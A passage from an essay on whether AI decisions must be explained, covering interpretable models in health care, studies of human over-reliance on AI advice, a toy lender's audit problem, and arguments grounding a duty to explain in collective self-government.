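The inference was sensible but missed other problems. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the network had probably learned too. The rule-based method had no rules about them, so nobody noticed them until a generalized additive model (GAM) showed them. A GAM is a modern, readable model that adds up a separate effect for each factor, as the toy lender adds up points. Such models seem to be as accurate as neural networks on health care problems,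 and developers can edit out a dangerous effect once they see it.

The case fits Jensen's description slightly better than Sullivan's. The records strongly supported the link between asthma and survival, but the reason for it was missing. The case also shows that understanding can help establish whether a system is reliable, because it can reveal a test that nobody has run.

### Accuracy after people get involved

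Buijsman argues against the reliability view even if only outcomes matter. The relevant outcomes are then the final decisions, which people usually make using the system's output. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They got 53.9% right, while people without help got 55.5%.

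People can also trust an accurate system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a system that was 85% accurate judged candidates worse than those with one that was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system also spent less time on the task and clicked less.

These results refute the idea that a more accurate system always leads to better decisions. They don't show that explanations would help, and on average explanations have added very little accuracy. Buijsman replies that people in these experiments also failed to predict what the AI would do, so the explanations probably hadn't given them any understanding. That reply doesn't fit the apartment experiments, where a simple formula helped people predict the model's output but not the apartments' prices.

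A more encouraging study, which used reasoning puzzles, found that people who got only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than people who also got explanations, and continued to do so after it began making more mistakes. Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct errors later. A loan applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still want to argue that the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them, but she can't do that without knowing how the lender reasoned.

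Buijsman concedes that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that leads to better results despite all this. The evidence therefore supports testing people and software together more than it supports a general duty to explain. Buijsman proposes using opaque systems where people can explain the final decision without relying on those systems. For example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee decides the rest without AI advice and can give reasons for a rejection.

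The toy lender could copy this. It would approve everyone with at least 5 points and pass the rest to an officer who never sees the score. Every refused applicant could then get an explanation from the person who refused her. But of the applicants in the regulator's 200 files, the officer would see 80 born abroad and 20 born in the country. If the officer approved half of each group, the lender would refuse 40 people born abroad and 10 born in the country. Each refusal might have a good explanation, but the fourfold difference would come from the opaque step that decided who faced the officer. The arrangement helps an individual contest a decision, but somebody still has to audit the system's part in it.

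### When AI checks its own work better than people can

All of these arguments assume that people can improve the result. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding ask what reasons for understanding remain when people can't, because AI both produces and verifies results more reliably than they would. They use mathematics as a current example. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by AI, with supporting proof material. Fields Medal winners have warned that using mathematical problems to benchmark AI can prioritize solutions over human understanding. A correct proof that nobody has understood settles a question without giving anyone the insight mathematicians wanted from the answer.

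Zhu, Lu and Ding list four reasons for people to understand things. One is effective action, which includes finding and correcting faults, and it becomes less important as AI improves. The other three don't depend on people being better than AI at anything.

| Reason | What understanding does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency | Helps people decide what they want | Someone learns what different careers involve and changes her plans |
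| Collective governance | Helps people decide together and hold decision-makers responsible | Representatives of a community learn who would benefit from a public investment and who would bear the risk |
| Epistemic value | Is worth having for its own sake | Someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity |

Supporting these purposes need not cause delays. An AI system could repair a fault, check the repair and put it into use while an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy and tries other solutions. The engineer's work would not contribute to the repair, but it would still take time and money. Zhu, Lu and Ding accept that nobody should pursue greater understanding regardless of cost or consent, and they leave open how society should pay for it.

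Curiosity is a poor basis for a legal duty to explain. The applicant may want to know how a neural network detects risky borrowers, but that isn't enough to oblige a lender to spend a fortune finding out. Explanations that satisfy curiosity are better treated as public goods. Once someone publishes a clear account of an AI-generated proof, everyone can read it without leaving less for others. Companies have little reason to pay for such accounts, so governments could fund them as they fund basic research and museums.

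People's interest in forming their own aims supports a duty to explain in some cases. An applicant deciding whether to take a job in another city needs to know that moving will lower her score. The AI can't make this choice for her just by calculating well, because the choice depends on what she values. But this is again a case of informed self-advocacy, and what she needs to know is the lender's rule. People also have a broader interest in learning what kinds of lives are possible, but schools, libraries and good public information serve that interest better than a right against any particular company would.

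The strongest case for a duty to explain comes from collective self-government. Suppose an AI system can prove that a lending rule wrongly refuses 300 reliable borrowers for every 100 defaults it prevents. Whether to accept that tradeoff can't be settled by further checks. Legislators and the people they represent have to decide, and they need to understand the options. A law could require public bodies, and perhaps large lenders, to publish the kind of system-level justification that Pamuk proposes. A regulator could test whether people understand it by asking a panel of citizens to separate the technical findings from the choices that remain open, a test similar to an example in Zhu, Lu and Ding.

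People have a claim to make the decision themselves, even if an AI could predict what they would choose after careful thought. Similarly, an accurate election forecast doesn't give anyone authority to cancel the election. People can't really make the decision if they don't understand the options, so institutions have a duty to explain the aims, trade-offs and consequences. Citizens have no duty to learn about them and may prefer to leave the matter to others. Institutions would rarely have to explain how the network calculates.
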